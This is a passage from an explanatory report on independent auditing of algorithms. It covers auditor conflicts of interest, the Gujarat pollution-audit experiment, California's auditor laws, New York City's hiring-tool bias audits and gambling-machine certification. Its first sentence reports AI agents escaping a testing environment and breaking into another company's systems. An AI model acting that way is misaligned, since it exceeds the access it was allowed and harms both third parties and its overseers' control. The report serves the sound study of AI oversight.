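An investigation at OpenAI the month before shows how restrictive those conditions can be. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could examine only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

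Control over publication can matter as much as access to the model. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the audit company Parity, has turned down work when a company insisted on reviewing her audit before its release. Lam and colleagues would let the audited company check a draft only for factual errors and important omissions, so the auditor could still publish findings the company would prefer to hide.

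## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

In most algorithm audits, the organization being audited chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope, pays the bill and decides whether to offer more work the next year. An auditor who turns down a client over the right to publish, as Rumman Chowdhury did, loses the fee, and the client can hire someone who will accept its terms.

Suppose the company behind the résumé tool asks two firms for quotes. The first wants the original applicant files and plans to test each job separately. The second offers to check the company's own calculation for a third of the price. If the company picks the second firm, it gets an easier audit even though nobody has lied.

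An audit firm that wants to keep its client can also leave out the jobs or combined groups most likely to fail. It can accept a method that makes the results look better, such as pooling different jobs, which can turn two failing impact ratios into a perfect 1.0. It can also describe a ratio of 0.79 as "broadly in line with the four-fifths rule" and put the limitations on the last page.

An auditor may favor a client without meaning to mislead anyone. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency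 paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

Letting the company being audited choose its auditor has advantages. The company knows what expertise its product requires, and competition keeps fees down. Auditors also have reputations to protect, which gives them a reason to be rigorous, but a client that only wants a pass will look for an auditor known to be lenient.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

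Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test a different arrangement. Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit since 1996. Under the existing system, each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for algorithm audits. Auditors needed a certificate and had to renew it every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

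The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
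- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants that were under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new rules, that figure was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower.

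Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on better firms joining the scheme.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, gives the fall as 28%. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit, so plants slightly over it had less reason to clean up. Capping the top 1% of readings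 roughly halves the estimated fall, so the average also depends partly on a few extreme readings.

Because plants received all the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the figures if there were no repeat readings, and plants could continue to seek out lenient auditors if auditors were not randomly assigned.

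The researchers tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

### What carries over to algorithms

Algorithm auditors have much the same conflict of interest, since they also depend on repeat business, but the remedy is harder to copy. In Gujarat, a college could check whether an auditor's figure was about right by measuring the same pollutant at the same chimney.

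A regulator could similarly have a second auditor recalculate an impact ratio from the original applicant file, which would expose any records the company had left out. Even a modest chance of a repeat test should deter an audit firm with many clients. If a firm falsifies ten audits and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, there is an 89% chance that the regulator repeats at least one.

Two honest auditors may disagree about whether it is fair for a hiring tool to predict how long an employee will stay, and no measurement can settle the question. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second auditor, they would have a reason to use the most common method, even if it was a bad one. Paying auditors for accuracy therefore suits calculations better than judgements. For judgements, a regulator can check whether the auditor examined the relevant evidence and gave reasons.

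The second auditor also needs the same tool and data as the first. A vendor may have retrained its model within weeks, so it would have to keep a copy of the audited version and the test records. If those records include sensitive data, the deletion rule in Article 4a of the EU AI Act may not allow the vendor to keep that data.

An algorithm auditor may need weeks to understand a system, so randomly assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work. The random draw should include only auditors qualified for the type of system, since an expert on credit scoring may know little about medical scans.

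More honest reports probably changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants. An honest audit of a hiring tool may achieve much less if no regulator reads it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The auditee can't shop for a lenient auditor | It needs enough comparable auditors |
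| Fee pool | The auditee can't make payment depend on the result | Somebody must set fair fees, and secret payments remain possible |
| Cooling-off period | Auditors can't move straight into a job with the auditee, or the reverse | The audit firm still wants repeat business |
| Mandatory disclosure | Readers can see who paid and what the audit left out | Readers must notice the gaps and understand them |
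| Accreditation | Auditors must show that they are competent | A competent auditor can still be lenient |
| Oversight board | Somebody can inspect auditors and punish bad work | The board needs money, expertise and independence of its own |
| Legal protection for uninvited researchers | People the company did not choose can test its product | They still lack access to internal data |

The Gujarat results support combining random assignment, a fee pool and repeat tests. They also suggest that certificates and rotation are weak on their own, since Gujarat had both when auditors were filing false reports. Disclosure takes little effort, so there is little excuse for not requiring it. The pymetrics auditors, for example, published their contract and budget.

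Fee pools have some support in the AI industry. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, according to *SB 813* (2026), a California legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the proposal would also have each developer "engage" its own evaluator. A pool would make the evaluator less dependent on the developer's money, though the developer could still pick one it expected to be lenient.

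The usual model for an oversight board comes from accounting. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of US public companies under a private, non-profit board that decides who may audit, investigates complaints and imposes fines. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator recommended forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the act did not require it. In 2022, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed an oversight board for algorithm auditors.

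Uninvited researchers avoid the fee problem because the company doesn't pay them, but it can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore called for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish researchers who test AI models in good faith. Such a promise would have helped the New York University researchers whose accounts Facebook disabled.

Outsiders who design their own tests are not necessarily fully independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Groups that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. A researcher who uses a developer's free computing credits has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer, much as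 an auditor paid by the developer does.

### Accredited certifiers and ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, sets rules for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for management-system certifiers, including what the audit team must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. The general rules bar certifiers from certifying a management system they designed for a client.

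A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that a certifier meets these rules. The certifier then audits the company, usually for a three-year certificate with yearly checks. The company that makes the résumé tool would still choose and pay its certifier, although the certifier could lose its accreditation for poor work.

Accreditation is useful because it gives somebody the power to inspect the certifier. But even a well-qualified certifier checks a company's management system, not its products. In some product fields, officially authorised notified bodies still approved unsafe products.

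### California's registry for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither law requires a company to have its AI audited, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements".

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants provide their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, but they don't have to pass an exam. The agency must say on its website that registration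 is not an endorsement.

A registered auditor must give the auditee a signed and dated report that includes:

- the scope and aims of the audit;
- the results and the evidence for them;
- suggested remedies for each problem, where appropriate;
- whether the auditee follows its own safety standards, where these are within the scope;
- anything the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access.

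The last item makes it harder for an auditor to hide a narrow scope. However, the law does not require anyone to publish the report, so a rejected job applicant may never see it. The auditor must keep the report and supporting evidence for ten years.

AB 1405 bars an auditor from taking on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An auditor may not audit its own work, such as a control system it designed for the client. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the auditee during the audit.

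The enacted version of AB 1405 lets auditors work for the auditee as soon as the audit ends. An earlier draft would have barred them from doing so for 12 months to prevent collusion, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025). Under the enacted law, reasonable payment for the audit does not count as a prohibited interest, so the auditee may choose the auditor and pay the fee. New York City's rule for hiring-tool auditors also allows the auditee to pay.

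Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of AB 1405's detailed rules on reports and independence. For other auditors, enforcement depends largely on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can remove an offender from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem. The law doesn't require routine repeat tests like those in Gujarat.

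SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the same agency must set criteria for joining this tier and procedures for suspending members. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the organisations may still hope to be hired again. The law explicitly lets companies release or use an AI system without using one of these organisations or undergoing an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also calls the framework voluntary.

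Earlier drafts of SB 813 were stronger in some ways. One would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits and decide when an auditor should lose its registration. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise in fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. The final law replaced the commission with the agency and working groups.

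An earlier version of the law would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model, which would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. Under the enacted version, a qualifying audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case.

### Whether there are enough auditors

The legislative analysis that described Anthropic's proposal also found, in July 2026, that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI. Legislators had removed audit duties from some bills, and Newsom had vetoed another, which covered companion chatbots. Technology and business groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and that there were too few standards and resources for complex audits.

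Those groups were opposing AB 1405 at the time, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage. But the field does lack an agreed qualification, which makes it hard to count qualified auditors. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, expected people to move into the work once companies needed it.

Demand is now growing, mainly for audits of the most advanced AI models. StateScoop reported that Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 requiring large developers of these models to hire an outside auditor every year. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that they must publish a summary of the findings. A draft federal bill from June would require audits twice a year by licensed organisations. In MLex (2026), Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicts that 2027 will be "the year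 of the AI audit".

As the committee describes it, the draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have a government centre license auditors, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and review their audit results. The centre could suspend or revoke the licence of an auditor that broke the rules. Developers would still hire their own auditors, but only from those the centre had licensed.

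Audits of the most advanced models deal mainly with catastrophic risks and internal controls, so they show little about the demand for bias tests, though both kinds of work may draw on some of the same specialists. The supply of auditors is also limited in different ways. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and many of the people who understand those models have worked for one of them. Hiring and lending tools are simpler to test, but there are far more of them. A short course in selection rates and significance tests could train many people to do the calculations, but judging whether a tool measures what a job requires takes much more experience.

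### The case against heavy licensing

Auditors will pass the cost of licensing on to their clients. Suppose a licence costs $100,000 a year in fees, staff time and paperwork (an invented figure). A firm that does 200 audits a year can recover this by adding $500 to each bill, while a firm that does five would have to add $20,000. Small specialist firms might leave the market, and small vendors might not be able to afford an audit.

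A market with few suppliers can also make auditors harder to discipline. If only four firms hold a licence, a regulator that suspends one may leave its clients without an auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that large, established firms have more reputation to lose, which should encourage careful work. But they add that in the US, even very concentrated markets have not reliably produced honest reports without oversight.

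Strict licensing could also exclude journalists and academics. ProPublica needed no licence to investigate COMPAS, and neither did the university researchers who found racial bias in a health-care algorithm. If only licensed firms could test algorithms, companies would have a new way to discredit or block such work. AB 1405 largely avoids this problem because it covers only people who assess AI on behalf of somebody else, and only when they audit controls needed to comply with state law. A reporter who tests a chatbot and publishes the results should not need to register, though a university team hired by a company might.

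The objections to licensing are strongest when everyone who tests an algorithm must hold a licence. They are weaker when a law relies on an auditor's opinion, for example to decide whether a company may sell its product, because a bad audit can then do more harm. But certification did not stop auditors in Gujarat from reporting false readings. Even when a law relies on audits, a regulator with a limited budget would probably get more from repeating a random sample of them than from examining every licence applicant's paperwork.

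## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to make companies commission independent bias audits of their hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) spent much of the next 18 months writing detailed rules and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023. There is more evidence about this law than about any other bias audit requirement, and most of it is discouraging.

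### What an employer has to do

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results on their websites. The law covers jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, and remote jobs tied to such an office. It puts the duty on employers because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction.

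The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, category or recommendation that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The Council did not define "substantially", but DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits it to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

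Suppose the hospital group is in New York. If it rejects everyone who scores below 70 on the résumé tool, the law applies. If the score counts for 40% of the decision, a recruiter's rating for 35% and a typing test for 25%, the law still applies. If the score and the recruiter's rating count for 50% each, it doesn't, because the score no longer counts for more than each of the other factors. The software and the applicants are the same in all three cases, and applicants can't see the weights.

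According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or chooses people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. A search of registered job seekers, like the one audited in Barcelona, would therefore probably fall outside the law.

The auditor can be anyone who is capable of impartial judgement, had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and has no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, whereas California will have a registry from 2029.

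The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, for up to 23 ratios. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The auditor should use "historical data" from the tool's real use. If there are too few of these records, the auditor can use "test data", which the rules define as any data that aren't historical. The published summary must include the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

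Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool, and explain which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The statute requires the notice to let a candidate "request an alternative selection process", but DCWP's rules don't require employers to provide one. Employers can refuse unless another law requires an accommodation, for example for a disability, so this is much weaker than the right to opt out described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

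The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year at the top rate would cost $547,500. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reported that DCWP's penalty schedule starts at $375.

These penalties don't depend on what the audit finds. DCWP's rules include a made-up example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer would have to publish that figure but could keep using the tool under Local Law 144. Other discrimination laws still apply, including the city's own, which its Commission on Human Rights enforces.

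### Three drafts of the rules

DCWP published drafts in September and December 2022 and adopted the final rules in April 2023. The December draft changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus". *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examined the 46 public comments on that draft. Software vendors and hiring platforms mostly found the rules too broad, while civil-society groups found them too narrow. Many of those groups wanted DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. DCWP kept the test, as industry commenters wanted.

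People who knew the drafting process told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Labour unions, whose members the law might have helped most, hardly took part in the consultation. But industry didn't win every argument. One platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team, which DCWP didn't allow, and the final rules slightly widened the description of machine learning. Even so, Groves and colleagues conclude that the definition became so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt. (Some of the researchers had themselves commented on the rules.)

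### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports on a search for employers' bias audits by 155 Cornell University students in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to applicants. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants.

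The search can't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a visible audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool at all, or may use one that it considers exempt. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have published an audit somewhere the students didn't find, or commissioned one and hidden the results. An outsider can't tell which of these employers are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

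They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but people in the audit business told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

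An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise against publishing audit results. A rejected applicant could use a published impact ratio of 0.7 as evidence in a lawsuit, while an employer that doesn't publish risks only a fine, and only if the city notices. The law therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason not to publish them.

### What the auditors say

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the field well. Getting the data was often harder than doing the calculations. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no obligation to share them with the auditor. Some interviewees said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access.

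Weak guidance on data also leaves room for cheating. One auditor said that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Other auditors described bad practice that may not have been dishonest. One client had no data on applicants' sex, so it assumed half were women, as in the general population. Auditors also reported guessing race and sex from names, which DCWP forbids.

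The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor is. Some only prepared clients for an audit, while others did the calculations, advised on how to reduce bias, or certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. Some employers had used their own staff, arguing that people from a different department were independent. DCWP's ban on auditors who work for the employer seems to rule this out.

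Most interviewees still liked the law's aim. One compared it to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the others. Some said the audits had made clients write down for the first time what their software did, and had given ordinary staff a say in how the company used it. Auditors earn money from this work and might be expected to praise it, so their criticism is more credible than their praise.

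### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report, more than 98% use software to track applicants, much of it automated.

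Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with finding nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit can include many ratios. A full audit has 23, three of which are 1.0 by definition because they belong to the top group in each comparison. If each of the other 20 had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, 46% of full audits would include at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

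Many reports lacked basic information. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits or the date the employer began using the tool in 86%, although the law requires the date. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1.0, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rules require. Some employers replaced their 2023 report with the 2024 one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared. For 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found no later report.

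In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. In several, applicants with missing data outnumbered those with complete data. The rules require auditors to report how many applicants have missing data, but not to consider how the missing data might change the results.

A few applicants can be enough to turn a pass into a fail. In another of DCWP's made-up examples, a tool selects 95 of 226 black men and 215 of 412 white men, a ratio of 0.806. These figures leave out another 250 applicants, counted in a note below them, whose sex or race is unknown. If two of those applicants were black men whom the tool rejected, the ratio would drop to 0.798.

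Under Gerchick and colleagues' worst-case assumption about applicants with missing data, 70% of the real ratios could be below 0.8. If these applicants instead had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share would still be 28%. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

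The rules let an auditor pool records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different jobs. An employer can rely on the resulting audit if it contributed some of its own records or has never used the tool, so the audit it publishes may cover few or none of its own applicants. Reports published by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on HireVue tools, seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling also hides bias in individual jobs, as the pymetrics data showed.

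About 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in another 9%. DCWP sets no standard for test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results measured how evenly the function spreads its numbers rather than how the hiring tool scores applicants. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Test data could be useful if the auditor ran realistic résumés through the actual tool, but the law doesn't require this.

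The audit's median cut-off is unrealistic because few employers use it. When the audit pools data from employers with different cut-offs, an applicant cannot learn how the tool affects people at the company they are applying to.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP's staff hadn't used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

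Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP's check therefore left out employers that had published no audits, where the most serious violations are likely to be.

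DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. In a small test, the state's auditors made 12 calls to 311, the city's helpline, and operators misdirected nine of them. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer the complaint was about. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which an applicant who never received the required notice is unlikely to know.

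In its reply, DCWP cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is weak because DCWP had hardly looked for evidence beyond waiting for complaints, of which it received two. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised to clarify how to complain, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the state had found.

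### New leadership in 2026

Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning the law firm WilmerHale sent its clients in November, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff, and that it has a new division for research and data analysis. Algorithmic decisions were among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

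New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. On its Local Law 144 page, DCWP tells people they can report a missing audit, summary or notice online. In August 2026, it still said there that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

More staff and data analysts address DCWP's complaint about resources, but they don't show that it is now checking bias audits, and it has many other laws to enforce. The clearest sign of change would be action against employers that had published no audit, since DCWP was very unlikely to find them under its old approach.

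### Faults of the law, the enforcement and the metric

The law has had some useful results. Gerchick and colleagues built a public data set on tools from 22 vendors, which researchers could hardly have done without compulsory publication. Eleven firms conducted the audits in that data set, so there is now a small market for these audits. Lawmakers elsewhere have a written procedure to copy or improve, and auditors such as Lam and colleagues have based more demanding criteria on it. At least one employer stopped using hiring tools for jobs in the city. But nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because most of the market can't be observed under null compliance, and employers don't have to publish how their recruiters performed before they used software.

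Better enforcement would solve only some of the problems. If DCWP checked every large employer and fined those with no audit, more reports would appear, and auditors would probably stop using random numbers. But the hospital group could still avoid an audit by giving the score and the recruiter's rating equal weight, and an employer could still use a tool with a ratio of 0.33.

Wright and colleagues blame the agency's passivity partly on the law, which they say gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's auditors concluded that the law allows such investigations but that DCWP rarely conducted them. DCWP's own check of 32 companies suggests the auditors are right, in which case the agency could have looked for missing audits from the start.

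Only the Council can fix the weaknesses in the statute. The law requires nothing of vendors, so auditors have to persuade them to share data, and it attaches no consequence to a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator publish all the audits in one place. This would make reports easy to find and stop employers from quietly replacing old ones.

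Other weaknesses usually blamed on the law are in DCWP's rules, which the agency can rewrite without a Council vote. The most important is the definition of "substantially assist". Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers would have less reason to reduce their reliance on the software, since doing so would no longer exempt them. This drawback is worth accepting because applicants and regulators could tell whether the law applied by looking at the software, without knowing how a company weighs its criteria.

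The rules also set the metric, including the median, the pooling of different jobs and the loose treatment of test data. Another weak provision lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is meant to avoid unreliable figures, but a minimum number of people would do this better than a percentage. In the "culture fit" example, which had 168 applicants, the auditor has to calculate ratios for groups of four. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900. In the reports Wright and colleagues studied, this provision removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups.

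The city should fix its definition of covered tools and its metric before it adds a pass mark. Wright and colleagues suggest a pass mark, even though any threshold would be arbitrary. With the present metric, a pass mark of 0.8 could easily do more harm than good. An employer could pass by pooling jobs that would fail separately, or by using convenient test data, while a small employer could fail because of the scores of four people. Employers with poor results would also have even more reason to claim that their tools are exempt.

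## Certification by testing the product: gambling machines, voting machines, medical software and car emissions

New York City requires hiring tools to be tested but never set a standard for an acceptable result. Regulators of gambling machines, medical software and cars set standards and can keep products that don't meet them off the market. Voting machines go through a similar process, although federal certification is voluntary and each state chooses how much to rely on it.

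| Product | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling machines (Nevada) | State gaming regulators | Private laboratories registered with the state, which can also run its own tests | The machine returns at least 75% of the money wagered |
| Voting machines (US) | The federal Election Assistance Commission | Private laboratories accredited by the commission | At most one error per 500,000 ballot positions |
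| Medical software (US) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), often case by case | The manufacturer, whose evidence the FDA reviews | An eye-disease detector finds more than 85% of cases |
| Diesel cars (EU) | EU legislators | A testing body chosen by the manufacturer, reporting to a national authority | At most 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre |

In all four cases the manufacturer pays for the tests, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The regimes differ much more in what the regulator can check for itself.

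### Gambling machines

A slot machine's theoretical payout is the share of wagers it returns to players in the long run. To calculate it, an examiner multiplies the probability of each prize by its value, adds the results and divides by the wager. If a $1 spin pays $5 one time in 10 and $40 one time in 100, the payout is $0.50 plus $0.40, or 90%. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) sets a minimum of 75%. Rules published by the Iowa Legislature (2008) required a payout of 80% to 100% and top-prize odds of at least 1 in 50 million per game. An examiner can calculate both the payout and the odds from the machine's program, without playing it.

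The machine must also choose its outcomes at random. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a chi-squared test, which compares how often each outcome occurred ($O_i$) with how often it should have occurred ($E_i$):

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Suppose a reel has ten equally likely symbols. In 10,000 spins, each should appear about 1,000 times, and at Nevada's 95% level the machine fails if $\chi^2$ is above 16.9. If one symbol appears 900 times and the others split the remaining spins equally, $\chi^2$ is about 11 and the machine passes. If that symbol appears 870 times, $\chi^2$ is about 19 and the machine fails.

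A machine that ran through the ten symbols in a fixed order would score a perfect zero, and any player who noticed could win every time. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, therefore also requires outcomes to be independent and unpredictable, according to its *Gaming Device Control Programs*. Nevada is tightening its rule so that software random-number generators in machines approved from January 2027 will have to be cryptographically secure and pass a recognised set of randomness tests.

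To get a gambling machine approved, the manufacturer must hand over far more than most hiring-software vendors would. GLI's *Submit New Software*, a checklist from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, asks for complete source code, payout calculations and a program for testing the random-number generator. In Nevada, the laboratory must confirm that the code it reviewed produces the software it tested. It then signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the product meets the state's requirements.

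The laboratory also records a hash of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Machines must check their own programs whenever someone turns them on or opens the door, and must not run if the check fails. An inspector on the casino floor can display a machine's hashes and compare them with the approved ones. Nevada still relies partly on SHA-1, an old hashing method. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare two programs with the same hash and submit only the legitimate one, though the state also requires a keyed version of the check, which makes this harder.

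A manufacturer needs written permission before it changes anything that affects the result of a bet. New artwork is usually exempt. In an emergency, such as a flaw that lets players cheat, the regulator can approve a fix orally, and the manufacturer has 15 days to file the paperwork. GLI (2018) requires a new certificate for a random-number generator that moves to a different processor, even if its code stays the same.

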